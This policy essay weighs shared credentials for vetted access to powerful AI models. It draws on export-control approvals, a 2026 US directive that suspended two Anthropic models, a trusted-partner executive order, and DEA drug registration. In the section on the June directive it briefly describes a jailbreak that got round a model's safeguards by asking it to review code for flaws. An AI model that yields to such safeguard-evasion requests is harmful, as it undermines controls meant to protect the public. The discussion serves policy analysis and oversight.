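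An export can also happen within one country. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled chip designs to a colleague who is an Indian citizen on a work visa, the regulations treat this as an export to India, which lawyers call a deemed export, because the colleague could take the knowledge home. The rule covers technology and source code, and it exempts permanent residents and people with refugee or asylum status. An employer therefore has to know each worker's citizenship and immigration status. An ordinary driver's licence establishes neither, so a provider that had seen only that document couldn't apply the rule to its users.

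### Approving the customer instead

BIS created Validated End User status in 2007 for civilian companies in China, and soon extended it to India. Either the company or a supplier can request it. A committee of officials from Commerce, Defense, State and Energy considers whether the company does only civilian work, whether it has complied with US export rules, and whether it will let American officials inspect its sites. Approval must be unanimous. BIS then publishes the company's name in its regulations, with the sites and categories of items covered, and any exporter may ship those items to those sites without an individual licence. Before the first shipment, the exporter gets a written statement from the company that it will respect the conditions.

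This arrangement falls between shared review and shared approval. One decision removes the legal barrier for every supplier, but no supplier has to sell. Under a similar system for AI, Anthropic and OpenAI could each still reject a firm by their own criteria. The approval is also narrow, so a company approved for one factory can't send the same equipment to another, and a supplier can confirm this by reading the regulations.

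Removing a company is easier than admitting one, since it takes only a majority of the committee. The committee can base a removal on inspections and compliance records, but a company can also lose its status when the government changes its policy. The South Korean memory-chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix both run large plants in China. In October 2023, a year after tightening controls on chipmaking equipment, the US government broadened the two companies' status so that the plants could keep receiving most American tools. On 29 August 2025, under a new administration, BIS announced it would remove both companies' plants from the list, along with a plant in Dalian that SK Hynix had bought from Intel. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC lost the same status for its plant in Nanjing.

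BIS said the removals closed a loophole that had favoured foreign chipmakers over American ones. It didn't accuse the plants of diverting equipment. The companies had about 120 days, until 31 December, before their suppliers would need individual licences, and BIS estimated the change would bring roughly a thousand more applications a year. It said it would license existing operations but not expansion or technology upgrades. By the start of 2026 all three companies had obtained annual licences, so their plants kept running.

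The estimate of a thousand applications gives some idea of how much work a portable approval saves. The removals also showed how much the plants depended on that approval, because a single decision affected every American supplier at once, although nothing about the plants had changed. A shared credential for AI access would carry the same risk. The long notice period helped, and similar notice would suit a change of policy toward security testers, but it would be reckless if the government had caught a credential holder attacking hospitals.

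### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic launched Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with safeguards for general use, on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department about both models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic said the order covered any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

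Commerce had used what export lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for exports it could previously make freely. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that Commerce sends such letters fairly regularly to makers of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment, usually about specific customers in China. This letter covered every foreigner in the world, which was unprecedented.

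According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern, but officials had told the company about a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In a demonstration, it had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities without a jailbreak. The government didn't publish its evidence, so outsiders couldn't judge how serious the problem was.

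Anthropic switched both models off for all users, including Americans. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time. Anthropic told customers that blocking only foreigners wasn't technically feasible at short notice. Its older models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed internal controls to establish users' nationality.

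A shared credential that included verified citizenship and immigration status might have kept some people working that weekend. Suppose nine of the forty testers were foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't have identified those nine from an approval issued to the whole firm. With individual credentials, it could have locked out only them, provided it had already built a way to act on the credentials. Individual credentials would have done little for Fable, which Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, because almost none of them had been vetted this way.

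On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not cover Fable 5, the version built for the public, which remained unavailable. Mythos 5 returned first, despite its looser safeguards, because the government knew who would be using it.

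Like Validated End User status, the exemption covered an approved organisation's staff, so a partner didn't have to separate its American engineers from its foreign ones. But it lifted a requirement that applied only to Anthropic, for one model, and the partner couldn't use it with another company.

That day, at the government's request, OpenAI also began a limited release, offering its new models first to a small group of trusted partners whose identities it had shared with the government. It called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later releases. Unlike Anthropic, it had received a request, and no public order required it to comply.

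Lutnick lifted the controls on both of Anthropic's models on 30 June. His letter ended the licence requirement for any "export, reexport, or in-country transfer, including deemed export or deemed reexport" (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. Lutnick said officials had worked with the company for two weeks to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on 1 July.

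### The disputed legal grounds

Commerce cited two powers in the June letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations also let BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

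Both have to be interpreted broadly to cover a chatbot. Export law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, such as the blueprint for a controlled engine. Mayer Brown pointed out that the letter didn't identify any items that people would need Fable or Mythos to develop, produce or use. An earlier rule, issued in January 2025 and never enforced by the Trump administration, covered model weights but not models as such. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief could copy them.

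Commerce also treated the use of a model over the internet as a release of the technology, although a customer who queries Mythos receives an answer while the weights stay on the provider's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote use of cloud software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and companies had relied on those opinions since. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown argued that the bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power. The bill is good evidence of how legislators read the law, although they sometimes pass bills to remove doubt about existing law.

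The power concerning military intelligence had a firmer factual basis, because Mythos can find and exploit software flaws that a foreign intelligence service would value. But the rule names particular countries, and it is hard to see how a risk of diversion to Russia justifies requiring a licence for a Canadian paralegal.

Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued in federal court in Washington to have the directive set aside. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the complaint argued that the directive went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as its lawyers confirmed in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The court therefore did not rule on either power,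 and Commerce could try the same approach again.

The dispute over whether using a model from abroad counts as an export matters to a company considering accepting someone else's credential. If it does count, a tester in London could meet every provider's requirements and still lose access overnight. The credential would give the provider no defence unless the government had agreed to recognise it.

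### Trusted partners under Executive Order 14409

President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before the directive. A trusted partner, under this order, is an organisation chosen with the government's involvement to use certain frontier models early. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the text of the order, told agencies to set up a voluntary process within sixty days. It runs roughly as follows:

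1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking abilities.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to thirty days before the planned release to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, with the aim of promoting "secure innovation" and protecting critical infrastructure.

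Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government ninety days, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026). The law firm also notes that the order contains no criteria for choosing partners. The order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, but it doesn't automatically make these organisations trusted partners.

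The agencies met their deadline. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that a White House official said the framework was complete and talks on the next steps had begun. Much of the framework remained confidential, according to Tucker (2026) in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*. By early September federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the framework, and Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported criticism from the advocacy group Protect Democracy.

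Little is public about how selection works now. In June, Anthropic's partners needed the government's approval because a legal restriction was in force, while OpenAI told officials which partners were taking part. The order lets either side propose names. It doesn't specify who decides if they disagree, or give a rejected organisation any way to appeal.

It is also unclear whether one list serves several providers. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership of a "trusted partner" programme that gives companies early access to the most advanced models, which sounds like a single list. The order has developers collaborate with the government on selecting partners, but does not require one developer to accept another's. In June there were two groups, for two companies' models, and neither company announced that its partners could use the other's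 models. The government may well keep a single list of approved organisations, but until it publishes a rule that carries membership across providers, a partner would be unwise to assume that approval for one company's model applies to another's.

| Approval | Who or what it covers | Suppliers who can use it | Are the criteria public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary export licence | One exporter's described transactions | That exporter | Largely |
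| Validated End User | A company, at listed sites and for listed items | Any exporter | Yes, and so is the list |
| Exemption of 26 June 2026 | Certain partners and their foreign staff | Anthropic, for Mythos 5 | No |
| Trusted partner under the order | An organisation selected for early access | Not established | No |

Even a common list would cover only part of what elevated access requires. Trusted partners get a model early, sometimes by only a few weeks, but a penetration tester needs fewer refusals for as long as the work lasts. The list also seems designed for organisations that defend critical infrastructure. A bank could plausibly qualify, but the outside firm that tests its servers might not, and a university virologist would have little reason to apply to a cybersecurity programme.

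### The case for a government issuer

A government has information about applicants that no company can get. It can check citizenship and immigration status against its own records, and its intelligence agencies may know that a respectable-looking firm works for a foreign intelligence service. AI companies can screen names against published sanctions lists, but front companies are set up to avoid appearing on them. The government's information is probably the strongest reason to involve it, and Anthropic already relies on that information when the government jointly reviews applicants for Specialized Access.

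Officials can also enforce their rules more strongly than AI providers can. Lying on an export application is a crime, whereas a company that lies to Anthropic risks losing its account. Validated End Users must also accept inspections, which a model provider would struggle to demand from a customer on another continent.

A government issuer would also mean that rival providers didn't have to trust each other's approvals. OpenAI might hesitate to admit a firm because Anthropic had approved it, since Anthropic has its own commercial reasons for approving customers and wouldn't face the consequences of a mistake at OpenAI. A government list might raise fewer competition-law questions than one the companies drew up together.

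But the state would need enough competent people to do the work. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI strategy, doubted in June that the government had them. In *What Should Be Done*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he wrote that he knew of nobody in the administration with experience of frontier AI development. Staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, had reportedly been under orders to stop work for much of the crisis. Ball was about to join OpenAI, so he had an interest in how the government treated AI companies, though he presented the essay as his own view.

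Funding could also be a problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observed that the order relies on existing budgets. It also warned that concentrating sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems would give attackers a reason to target them. A national register of security testers would be equally attractive, since it would show a foreign intelligence service whom to impersonate or recruit.

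### Licensing in practice

The order explicitly states that it does not create a mandatory licence for new models. Ropes & Gray (2026) read this as reinforcing the administration's stated preference for voluntary cooperation, but the title of its analysis refers to "a voluntary framework with mandatory implications". A&O Shearman thought participation might become close to compulsory in practice, because a company that declined would risk national security scrutiny and reputational damage.

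When Trump signed the order, Ball argued that it established licensing in all but name, and he took the restrictions on Fable and on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as confirmation. He wrote that nobody, including the officials granting licences, knew what a company had to do to get one. With no agreed safety standard, an official's safest answer to any request for a public release would always be no.

Ball thought this would do economic damage quickly. AI companies recover much of the cost of a frontier model in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up, so each week of delay is expensive. Companies have also built data centres expecting to sell to the whole world, and sales to a hundred approved firms wouldn't pay for them. Ball also had a political worry, that the organisations with early access would mostly be ones that were already rich and powerful, and the public wouldn't be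 able to see how they used that access.

Ball predicted at least a few months of muddling through, but the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models within days, and the company has since released later versions of Fable to everyone. The government evidently didn't go on to refuse every public release, but it did show that it could demand one company's compliance by letter and get another's by asking, which is most of what Ball meant by licensing.

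The danger for a shared credential is that a government list of approved users gradually becomes a requirement for access. Providers might adopt the list because it saved them work, and a provider that later admitted someone off the list would have to justify that decision if anything went wrong. Firms outside the list could then be refused by every provider, even though no law excluded them. Validated End User status avoids much of this problem because a company without it can still receive goods under an ordinary licence. An AI list would need a similar alternative, and the simplest would be for each provider to do its own vetting.

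### Secret criteria and favouritism

An organisation that doesn't know the criteria can't prepare an application or tell whether officials misapplied them. A provider that relies on the list can't tell either, because it doesn't know what anyone checked. A partner might be on the list because inspectors examined its security, or because it runs an important pipeline. The security inspection would be a good reason to give it an exploit-writing model, but running a pipeline would justify little more than early warnings about vulnerabilities.

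Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to rule out. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, described a dispute that began months before the June directive. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, seeking exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the models in February, and the Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk". Some observers saw the June directive as further punishment. Ball wrote on X that he couldn't tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic or extreme concern about national security.

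The evidence supports suspicion more than a conclusion. Two weeks later, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new models, which suggests officials were worried about what such models could do, whoever made them. But it gave Anthropic an order rather than a request, and it never published the evidence that might have explained the difference.

Customers could come into conflict with the government as easily as providers do. A security firm might, for example, embarrass a federal agency by publishing flaws in its systems. While each provider does its own vetting, the firm can apply elsewhere if one provider is wary of accepting it. If all providers relied on one secret list, an official could shut the firm out everywhere without having to give a reason. Public criteria wouldn't prevent that, but they would give the firm a standard to cite in court.

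### Allies on the outside

The June directive treated a British bank and a Russian intelligence officer alike. Kahn reported that Ball found this absurd from an administration willing to sell advanced AI chips to China. The exemption two weeks later went to US organisations, so their foreign employees regained access to Mythos before any foreign ally did.

Louise Marie Hurel, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, examined the longer-term effects in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. She expects allies that can lose access to a model overnight to build their own or rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and no foreign government can switch off. In Britain, an industrial coalition including BAE Systems had just announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Many of the most popular open models are Chinese, so American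 restrictions could increase China's influence.

They could also weaken the security argument for vetting. A credential works only for models with restricted access, and no provider can check a foreign user who switches to downloaded weights. Hurel acknowledges that closed models have kept an advantage in the hardest exploit work. For those tasks, at least, allied testers would lose capability by switching, and defenders would lose more than attackers who never expected approval.

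A list of American organisations would also waste evidence that providers already have. Anthropic accepts Britain's CHECK accreditation, but if a US list replaced Anthropic's own review, a firm trusted to test British government systems could be ineligible because it is in London. Several governments could instead each vet their own firms and recognise one another's decisions. That would suit a multinational provider, but each government would have to trust the others' intelligence checks, which few would explain in detail.

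### Publishing the criteria

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy think tank, would keep the trusted-partner programme but make it less secretive. Its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed in October that NIST publish "function-based" criteria for trusted-partner status after consulting the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA. These criteria would presumably depend on what an organisation does, such as running a power grid or repairing widely used software, which an outsider can check more easily than whether officials find it trustworthy.

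The same proposal would bring in outside assessors, but to examine models. At present the NSA's director both helps set the test for covered models and decides which ones meet it, so nobody independent can catch an error. The Federation would give the assessment to research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and those run by MITRE, which work under government contracts and don't depend on AI companies for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do for cloud services under FedRAMP.

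FedRAMP would be a good model for vetting users too, though the Federation doesn't go that far. Under FedRAMP, an independent assessor examines a cloud service and writes up the evidence. Agencies can reuse that file, but each decides for itself whether to use the service. In a similar shared review for elevated access, an assessor would examine the forty-tester firm once. The government could add the results of its own confidential checks, and Anthropic and OpenAI could each read the file and decide whether to grant access.

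Hurel would start from the established security principles that access should be no wider than the task needs and that it should expire. She asks whether thirty days of government access is the minimum a cyber review needs or just the figure the parties could agree on, and a firm might reasonably ask the same about the length of its own approval. She also thinks common criteria would strengthen AI companies against political pressure, because a government would have to challenge a published standard instead of bargaining with each company alone. The June letters make this plausible, since Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated separately and got different terms.

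Publishing criteria could help impostors, who can build a company to match them. Anthropic already runs that risk with its published list of acceptable accreditations, as does BIS with Validated End Users. Both partly protect themselves by checking facts that are hard to fake, such as a year-old bug bounty programme or a factory that inspectors can visit. The government could publish what an organisation must do to qualify and keep its intelligence checks secret, provided it told rejected applicants whether they had failed the published requirements or the secret checks.

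Standards also take time to develop, and models change every few months. Hurel suggests agreeing first on a basic vocabulary, minimum disclosures and published criteria for trusted status, with formal standards to follow. Even these first steps would let a foreign firm find out whether it could qualify, which it cannot do under the present programme.

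## Controlled-substance registration as a model

Competing drug distributors in the United States already accept the same government credential. A pharmacy registered with the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can buy oxycodone from any registered distributor, and it doesn't need new government approval to change distributors or use several at once. DEA counted 2,043,866 registrants on 3 April 2023, including 1,394,320 physicians, 69,807 pharmacies and 645 distributors. Unlike the trusted-partner programme, the scheme has published rules, and DEA must offer applicants a hearing before rejecting them.

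Registration also failed to stop licensed companies from supplying pharmacies that sold opioids illegally. Much of the failure occurred after the credential check, when each distributor monitored only its own sales and DEA made little use of the totals across distributors.

### State licence first, then federal registration

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts the drugs it controls into five schedules by their medical use, their potential for abuse and the dependence they cause. Heroin is in Schedule I, for drugs with no accepted medical use, and oxycodone is in Schedule II. Businesses and professionals that make, distribute, prescribe or dispense these drugs must generally register with DEA, and the drugs may lawfully pass only from one registrant to another until they reach a patient. DEA calls any leak from this closed system "diversion".

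A new pharmacy goes through roughly these steps:

1. It gets a licence from its state. DEA leans on this licence so heavily that it has told registrants not to request a change of address until the state has licensed the new premises.
2. It applies to DEA on the form for its line of business. DEA has one form for pharmacies, hospitals and practitioners, another for manufacturers, distributors and researchers, and a third for narcotic treatment programmes.
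3. It names the schedules it wants to handle, gives details of its state licence and answers questions about past misconduct. A handout from the University of Wisconsin School of Pharmacy lists these parts of the form.
4. It repeats the process for every site, because the Code of Federal Regulations requires a separate registration for each principal place of business.

The credential covers only a specific activity, set of schedules and address. Employees work under the business's registration and don't need their own, much as the forty testers would work under their firm's approval at Anthropic or OpenAI.

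DEA must also decide whether a registration serves the public interest. For a distributor, it considers the company's controls against diversion, its compliance with state and local law, any drug convictions, its experience, and anything else relevant to public health and safety. These criteria leave officials plenty of discretion, but an applicant can read them in advance and argue about them before a judge.

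### How a supplier checks the buyer

*Other security controls for non-practitioners*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a distributor to make a "good faith inquiry" with DEA or the state before shipping anything to a buyer it doesn't already know is registered. DEA gives registrants an online tool for this. The inquiry confirms that the registration exists, but provides little evidence that the person placing the order has any right to use it.

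For drugs in Schedules I and II, the Act therefore also requires a written order from the buyer on an official form. Buyers can sign these orders electronically through DEA's Controlled Substance Ordering System (CSOS). Each person who will sign must first pass an online identity check, list the registrations they may buy for and upload the power of attorney that authorises them, according to *Requirements for obtaining a CSOS digital certificate*, in the Code of Federal Regulations. DEA's certification authority then issues a digital certificate that includes the signer's name and the registered location. The buyer signs each order with a private key, and the supplier verifies the certificate with DEA before filling the order, according to DEA's *About Digital Certificates*.

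This is close to what a shared AI credential would need, because one issuer checks the signer once and every competing supplier can confirm the result without contacting its rivals. The rules also cover stolen and outdated credentials. The version of *Obtaining and Using Digital Certificates for Electronic Orders*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, that predates DEA's October 2025 amendments prohibited back-up copies of the private key and required the holder to report a confirmed theft within 24 hours. The holder also needed a new certificate whenever the registration expired or the facts behind the certificate changed. But DEA doesn't require electronic ordering, so suppliers can't assume that every buyer has a certificate.

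### Suspicious orders from registered buyers

A valid registration isn't enough to justify filling an order. Distributors must also run a system that detects suspicious orders and report those orders to DEA. DEA's *Suspicious Orders (SORS) Q&A* gives unusual size, unusual frequency and substantial deviation from a normal pattern as examples of what makes an order suspicious, but notes that the list isn't complete.

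In *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2017), a federal appeals court considered a distributor that had such a system and mostly ignored it. DEA had accused Masters, which supplied pharmacies across the country, of filling suspicious orders from rogue internet pharmacies. In 2009 Masters settled for $500,000 and promised to do better. It then built a computer program that set each customer's limit for a drug at the customer's highest monthly purchase over the previous six months. The program held any order that pushed the customer's 30-day total over the limit, as well as orders that came too often or at odd times.

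Employees were then supposed to phone the pharmacy, ask for an explanation and verify it independently. They also had to get a list of everything the pharmacy had dispensed in the last month and compare it with the order. If the explanation and the list were both consistent with the order, they could ship it. Otherwise they had to refuse the order and report it.

DEA found that on hundreds of occasions they did neither. Employees deleted some held orders. They cut others to a size that no longer triggered the hold and shipped the smaller amount. A Florida pharmacy called City View explained its large oxycodone orders by saying it served two small nursing homes and was near a medical centre, but Masters had no record that anyone had asked for the names of the homes. Employees filled other orders "with reservation", which shows that they had doubts and did not tell DEA about them.

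The legal dispute was about how much doubt should trigger a report. The administrative law judge thought Masters had to report a held order only if its staff concluded that the pharmacy was likely to be diverting drugs. She found one failure under that test and recommended against revocation. DEA's acting head overruled her, because suspicion requires much less evidence than likelihood. The appeals court agreed with DEA in an opinion by Judge Pillard, ruling that an order the program had held as unusual was suspicious unless somebody investigated and dispelled the suspicion. The court upheld the revocation of Masters' registration.

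DEA's reading fits the purpose of the reports better. A distributor sees only part of a pharmacy's business, so it often can't tell whether diversion is likely. Investigators can combine weak signals from several companies, but only if the companies report them. When Masters' employees reduced an order, they may have kept some tablets from being diverted, but DEA never learned that the pharmacy had tried to buy more. Similarly, if an AI provider refused a vetted customer's worst requests without reporting them, other providers wouldn't know the customer had made them.

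The case also shows that a supplier can learn a lot about a pharmacy without counting tablets, including facts that would not appear on its registration. At one pharmacy, customers paid cash for 85% of controlled-substance prescriptions. Another was buying oxycodone from Masters at $39 when insurers reimbursed $32, which made it hard to see how legal sales could be profitable.

After Masters, DEA brought a similar case against another distributor, Morris & Dickson, over thousands of unreported large orders for oxycodone and hydrocodone. In *Morris & Dickson Co., LLC; Decision and Order* (2023), the agency concluded that the company hadn't shown it could still be trusted with its registrations.

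### Five suppliers and 20,000 tablets

Even a conscientious distributor can miss a buyer that splits its orders among several suppliers. Suppose five distributors each flag any pharmacy that orders more than 5,000 tablets of a drug in a month. A pharmacy that orders 4,000 from each would receive 20,000 tablets, four times the threshold, without being flagged.

Lower thresholds don't solve this. Each of the five distributors would have to flag everything above 1,000 tablets to guarantee that no buyer could get more than 5,000 from them combined. An honest pharmacy that bought 3,000 a month from one distributor would then trigger a report every month. A limit based on the customer's own history, like the one at Masters, catches sudden increases but not a steady 4,000. Such limits at the five distributors also wouldn't detect a customer opening an account with a sixth, because its orders from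 the first five wouldn't change.

Having several suppliers is not suspicious in itself either. Organisations interviewed by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, said that pharmacies use more than one distributor to protect themselves against shortages and price changes (*Drug Control*, 2020).

DEA did have the total, because manufacturers and distributors report their transactions to its Automated Reports and Consolidated Orders System (ARCOS), which receives more than 72 million of them a year from about 1,250 companies. In ARCOS, the five sales of 4,000 would appear under one pharmacy's registration number and add up to 20,000. In 2018 the chief executive of McKesson, a large distributor, told Congress that only DEA could see sales across the whole industry. He was right, though distributors had an obvious interest in pointing to DEA.

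But ARCOS records sales after they happen, and companies file monthly or quarterly. The Justice Department's inspector general, in *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019), found that DEA often waited a year for complete data. Officials preparing lists of suspect buyers from 2017 data had to wait until 2018. The database also left out some widely abused drugs, including the opioid tramadol and codeine cough syrup, so DEA didn't have the total for those either.

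### What distributors can see since 2018

Congress gave distributors some information about each other's sales in the SUPPORT Act of 2018, a law on the opioid crisis. *Records and reports of registrants*, in the US Code, now requires the government to tell manufacturers and distributors, at least quarterly, how many distributors supply each pharmacy or practitioner and the total quantity and type of opioids each one receives. The government doesn't have to name the other distributors.

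In the example, each distributor would learn that the pharmacy had five suppliers and was receiving five times as much as that distributor had sold it. That is enough to prompt a phone call, but the figures can arrive late because the government has until the 30th day after a quarter ends to release them. If the pharmacy started buying on 1 January, its distributors might not see the first total until 30 April, by which time it could have bought 80,000 tablets.

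The Act also made companies responsible for reviewing the figures. DEA may consider that the information was available when deciding whether to bring a case against a distributor, so a distributor can no longer defend itself by saying that it knew only its own sales. The law also states that access to the data doesn't release anyone from the duty to spot and report suspicious orders.

The first versions of DEA's lookup tool were clumsy. GAO reported that a distributor could query only one pharmacy at a time, although some supply thousands, and that each company got a single login. The tool gave the total number of doses without breaking it down by strength, even though some strengths are much more popular with people who abuse the drug. It also counted each warehouse as a separate supplier, so one company with five warehouses could appear as five distributors.

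Distributors asked for more detail, but DEA hesitated because officials worried that companies would use the data for market research or to learn about competitors' contracts with pharmacies. AI providers would have the same worry about a shared record of who uses which model. In the drug system, a government agency addresses this by collecting everyone's sales and returning only totals. GAO later accepted that DEA had dealt with all the limitations it had identified by May 2021.

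### What DEA did with the reports

Suspicious-order reports should have closed some of the gap because they cover unfilled orders. GAO counted at least 1.5 million reports that DEA had collected electronically since 2014, but DEA rarely used them to start investigations. GAO interviewed officials at eight of DEA's 23 field divisions, and those at only two said a report had been the main reason for opening a criminal case in the past year.

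The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that DEA's central database of suspicious orders held reports from only 8 of roughly 1,400 manufacturers and distributors. The others had sent their reports to local offices, and DEA couldn't find them when the inspector general asked to see them. GAO heard that some offices kept paper reports in accordion folders.

Report quality was also a problem because many companies flagged every order above a fixed number without giving a reason. Investigators couldn't tell theft from legitimate demand, such as a pharmacy ordering more because a new hospital had opened nearby. One field division called one company's reports "spot on" because the company visited the customer and described what it found. Most of the industry representatives GAO asked saw little value in sharing suspicious orders in real time, since companies define them differently and a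 competitor's flag would therefore be hard to interpret. AI providers would have the same problem with a shared list of flagged customers unless each entry gave the reason for the flag.

DEA opened a new central database in October 2019, with a required field for the reason. Using it was voluntary at first, but by 2024 DEA described it as the place where distributors must report. GAO has since closed all its recommendations as implemented, including one that DEA use algorithms to look for suspicious patterns in its data. The worst findings therefore describe the system until about 2020, a period that includes most of the years of harm from prescription opioids.

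### Suspension and revocation

DEA can revoke a registration slowly or quickly. In the slow process, DEA first issues an order to show cause, which gives its reasons for seeking revocation. The registrant has 30 days to request a hearing before an administrative law judge, who recommends a decision to the head of DEA. The registrant can keep trading in the meantime. Masters Pharmaceutical received its order in August 2013, DEA published the revocation in September 2015, and the appeals court ruled in June 2017.

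In an emergency, DEA can issue an immediate suspension order, which stops a registrant from handling controlled drugs before any hearing. DEA must show an imminent danger to public health or safety, which since 2016 has meant a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat that death, serious bodily harm or drug abuse will occur without the suspension.

DEA issued 59 immediate suspensions in the 2011 financial year. The number had fallen to 5 by 2015, before the 2016 law made the test stricter, and was 6 in 2017. The inspector general heard several explanations for the fall. Two big operations against Florida pain clinics had ended. In 2012 a judge temporarily blocked the suspension of Cardinal Health, a large distributor, because DEA's first evidence didn't show an imminent threat. DEA won after it produced the rest of its evidence, but its lawyers became more demanding about evidence. They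 also got on badly with the investigators, some of whom stopped bringing them cases.

Under the slow procedure, the head of the DEA took an average of 302 days to decide after receiving the judge's recommendation between fiscal years 2010 and 2017. The delays were shorter by the end of that period, though the figure for the last year is based on four cases.

Revocation also wasn't permanent. A registrant could reapply the next day, and DEA then had to prove again that it should refuse. One doctor who had lost a registration for serious misconduct moved to another state and applied through a different DEA office. That office granted a new registration even though the first office had raised concerns, a decision a DEA lawyer called "a terrible mistake".

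An AI credential would need both speeds of withdrawal, and a rule about reapplication from the start. If several issuers can grant the credential, a firm that loses it from one will apply to the others, as the doctor did. That would happen even if withdrawal worked perfectly on a technical level.

### False applications and stolen registrations

Applicants could get a registration dishonestly more easily than the formal steps suggest. DEA inspected manufacturers and distributors before registering them but rarely looked at doctors, and only two field divisions routinely investigated new pharmacies. The others registered any pharmacy with a valid state licence. Several investigators said that if applicants denied past misconduct, DEA approved them without asking the state boards. An official pointed out that with 1.7 million registrants, DEA couldn't know who was lying unless it already had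 the information.

A buyer could also acquire a registration by buying the company that held it. If one corporation bought an incorporated pharmacy outright, the pharmacy remained the same legal entity and could keep ordering under its old registration, and the new owner didn't have to tell DEA. A shared credential for security firms would have the same weakness unless a change of ownership triggered a new check. A foreign intelligence service could afford to buy a small penetration-testing company.

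Criminals can also misuse an honest person's registration. A doctor's DEA number appears on prescriptions for controlled drugs, so many people see it. A forger who copies it onto a stolen prescription pad gives the pharmacist a valid number. Investigators described rings in which street dealers worked with medical professionals and "runners" to obtain paper prescriptions by fraud and fill them at local pharmacies. DEA has allowed electronic prescriptions since 2010, but it hadn't required them when the inspector general reported, so forgers could keep using paper. One reason was that some small pharmacies lacked the computers.

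To impersonate a pharmacy to a distributor, a thief would need both the private key for electronic orders and a way to intercept drugs sent to the registered address. AI access lacks the second safeguard because a model's answer goes to whoever has signed in, wherever they are, so security depends almost entirely on the sign-in. Hardware keys help, as do restrictions like OpenAI's rule that GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from approved network addresses, which is probably the closest equivalent to shipping to a registered address.

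### What carries over to AI access

This division of labour would carry over well to AI. The state decides who may practise, the DEA decides who may handle which drugs and where, and each distributor still decides whether to fill an order. AI providers would likewise rely on a shared review of applicants, but each would also be responsible for monitoring what its customers do. A provider that treated the credential as the end of its duty would be making Masters' mistake with less excuse, because it can read the prompts, while a distributor never sees what happens to a tablet after the pharmacy sells it.

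The schedules would be much harder to copy. Oxycodone is in Schedule II no matter who makes it, so a registration for Schedule II means the same thing to every distributor. General-purpose AI models have no common schedule, which is why Daybreak Blue and Defense Access don't match. Until providers or a government agreed on common classes, a shared credential could show what the holder does but not which models the holder should have access to.

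DEA also has power over the suppliers. Distributors need registrations too, and one that ships carelessly can lose its registration and, with it, its business in controlled drugs. That threat makes competing distributors check customers' certificates and file reports, even though doing so costs money and sometimes loses them customers. At present, an AI provider that ignored a shared credential's rules would lose only its place in the scheme.

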